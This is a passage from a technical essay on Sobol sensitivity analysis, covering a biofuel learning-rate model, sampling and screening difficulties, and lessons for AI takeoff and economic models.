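| A, demonstration | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.34) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.57) |
| B, commercial | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.38) |
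| A, commercial | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.20 (0.18 to 0.23) |
| C, commercial | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.14 (0.13 to 0.16) |
| A, pilot | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.13) |
| B, demonstration | 0.05 (0.04 to 0.08) | 0.11 (0.10 to 0.13) |
| B, pilot | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.02) | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.03) |
| C, pilot and demonstration | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first-order indices sum to 0.67, so interactions account for a third of the variance. The commercial progress ratio of C has no detectable effect alone but a total-order index of 0.14, so it matters mainly in combination with other inputs. For example, if B and C both learn quickly at the commercial stage, they hold back A, which would otherwise tend to dominate. An analyst who ranked inputs by first-order index would probably drop C's progress ratio, as with k and σ in Tadepalli's model.

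The model contains no demonstration plants for C, so the zero for C's demonstration stage is a useful check on the code. Jadun and colleagues did not publish a one-at-a-time sweep, so their study shows how large the interactions are but not what a sweep would have missed.

### Practical difficulties

Jadun and colleagues compared three sets of formulas for estimating the indices and found that the newest gave the narrowest intervals. Production in billions of gallons caused rounding errors, which they reduced by subtracting an approximate average from every output. Takeoff outputs such as effective compute can span many orders of magnitude, so the largest runs would dominate the variance even after this correction, though taking logarithms first would help.

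They settled on a base sample of 2,000 because larger samples narrowed the intervals only slowly, and they advise other modellers to repeat this check. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models an economy after AI has taken over most work, shows why. It uses a base sample of only 64 for eight inputs, and some of its first-order estimates are negative. Its indices for people's behavioural responses are accurate only to within a factor of about two. Even so, the elasticity of substitution clearly accounts for almost all the variance in the government's net worth, with a total-order index of about 1.

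For models with more than about 20 inputs, Jadun and colleagues recommend screening first. Inman, Vimmerstedt and colleagues (2018) did this for the full Biomass Scenario Model in *Application of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis to a Large System Dynamics Model*. They used 3,525 runs of Morris screening to narrow 140 inputs to 20. They then added back three inputs that had failed the screening, as controls, and calculated Sobol indices from 192,000 runs.

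The screening could miss influential inputs. How long price support lasts for one type of ethanol proved to be among the strongest influences on total production before 2035, but screening on that output alone would have excluded it. Inman and colleagues kept it because they screened on six outputs.

This result is not strong evidence against Morris screening, because the inputs were selected by the standard error of μ* instead of μ* itself. An input with a large, constant effect has a standard error of zero and would fail that test. An analyst screening the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model should use μ* and screen separately for dates and durations.

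### What carries over to takeoff models

DICE and the biofuel model share two features that make takeoff models hard to sweep: their outputs feed back into their inputs to production, and small differences compound over decades. In both, interactions account for a large share of the variance, so takeoff modelers need evidence before assuming that interactions are small. These shares can't be applied to takeoff models, since they varied between policies even within DICE. Reed's slides also show the interactions in DICE growing over time, as the effect of substitutability does in GATE.

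Climate damage slows growth in DICE, and limited demand restrains production in the biofuel model. Unlike takeoff models, neither has a threshold beyond which its output becomes infinite, so neither has the cut-off problem of explosion dates.

The inputs to climate-economics and biofuel models are also easier to check than those of takeoff models. Economists can compare DICE with decades of records on population, output, emissions and temperature, although no one has observed the damage from several degrees of global warming. Biofuel modellers can take progress ratios from industries that have matured. Takeoff modellers also borrow from other fields, for example by estimating r from computer chess, but they have no completed takeoff to compare with their results.
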